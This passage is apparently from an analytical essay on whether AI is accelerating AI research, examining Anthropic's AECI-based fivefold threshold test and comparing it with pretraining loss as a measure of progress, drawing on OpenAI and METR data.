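The baseline is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66, well below 5. The 134 days match the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. To reach the threshold in that time, Anthropic would have needed to gain 30 points, to about 175.

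The verdict is fairly robust to measurement error. Anthropic's June calculation gave Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the earlier model's score is held at 145, the ratio becomes 2.3, with a range from 1.9 to 3.0, which is far below 5. However, that range includes Anthropic's threshold of 2, so the index is too imprecise to show whether the pace had doubled, whatever the cause.

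Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends on the period measured. Extending the same calculation to Mythos 5.1 gives a gain of 17 points in 281 days, or 22 points a year, and lowers the ratio to about 1.3. A short period makes the test sensitive to a single jump, while a long one delays the warning. The rule would need to specify the period in advance. It would also need to specify the version of the index, because AECI scores change when Anthropic recalculates them.

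The main objection is that the test ignores causes. Anthropic argues that extra staff, tools or computing power could push the overall pace past a threshold even when no feedback loop exists. This is a good reason not to treat the ratio as proof that AI is automating research. But outsiders can check a ratio, while they have to rely on Anthropic for most of the evidence about causes. A false alarm would also do much less harm than missing the start of a real feedback loop, especially if the first response were an independent investigation.

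A threshold of 5 seems too high for that purpose. If AI quadrupled the rate of progress while staff and computing power stayed the same, the model would be far above Anthropic's threshold but would still pass the common test. Anthropic could keep its own stricter threshold, but an outside investigator who wanted an early warning would have to start investigating at a much lower ratio. The investigator would then have to ask the same questions about causes that Anthropic asked in April.

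### Would pretraining loss be a better measure?

The AECI has no natural unit, and its scores change when other models or benchmarks enter the calculation. Pretraining loss avoids both problems. It measures how well a model predicts text during the first stage of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions or reason at length.

For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability *p* to what actually comes next, and

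loss = average of −log₂ *p*.

The loss is 1 bit if *p* is always ½, 2 bits if it is always ¼, and 0 if prediction is perfect. As long as the text stays the same, a new model can't change an old model's loss. The scale has no pool or anchor, and its unit has a fixed meaning.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR calculated from this data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI would have crossed the threshold if the fivefold test measured progress by loss. Anthropic's ratio on the AECI was below 3. The companies may have progressed at different speeds, but the choice of measure could also explain much of the gap.

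METR's result is more striking because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, suggest that the fall in loss should have slowed. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power each year, and each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%. The loss goes from 1.00 to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.70, so the yearly fall shrinks from 0.11 to 0.10 and then to about 0.09. A sevenfold acceleration needs an explanation other than steady growth in computing power, such as a much faster increase in computing power, better data or better training methods.

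In the same example, equal falls in loss don't represent equal amounts of progress, because each fall of 0.1 takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before. If we measured progress by the computing power that the old methods would have needed, the acceleration would be greater than sevenfold. Using a fixed unit prevents drift, but we still have to decide which kind of progress matters for a feedback loop.

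Loss also leaves out much of what worries Anthropic. Many recent gains come from training models after pretraining to reason and use tools, which may not change the loss at all. A model that predicts code better may also still lack the judgment to choose a good experiment. If OpenAI replaced the old code in its test with newer code written largely by AI, the text might become easier to predict. If it kept the same code, it would have to make sure that no copies entered the training data. Either way, outsiders can't repeat a test on private code.

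Pretraining loss therefore seems better than the AECI for detecting acceleration, at least in one important part of AI development, but no better for identifying the cause. A company could help narrow down the cause by also publishing, each year, the loss its methods achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Extra chips for the final training run would then not directly affect the result, so any improvement would have to come from better data and methods. The company would still have to find out how much of that improvement came from its models' work, and so far the main way to do that has been to ask the researchers.
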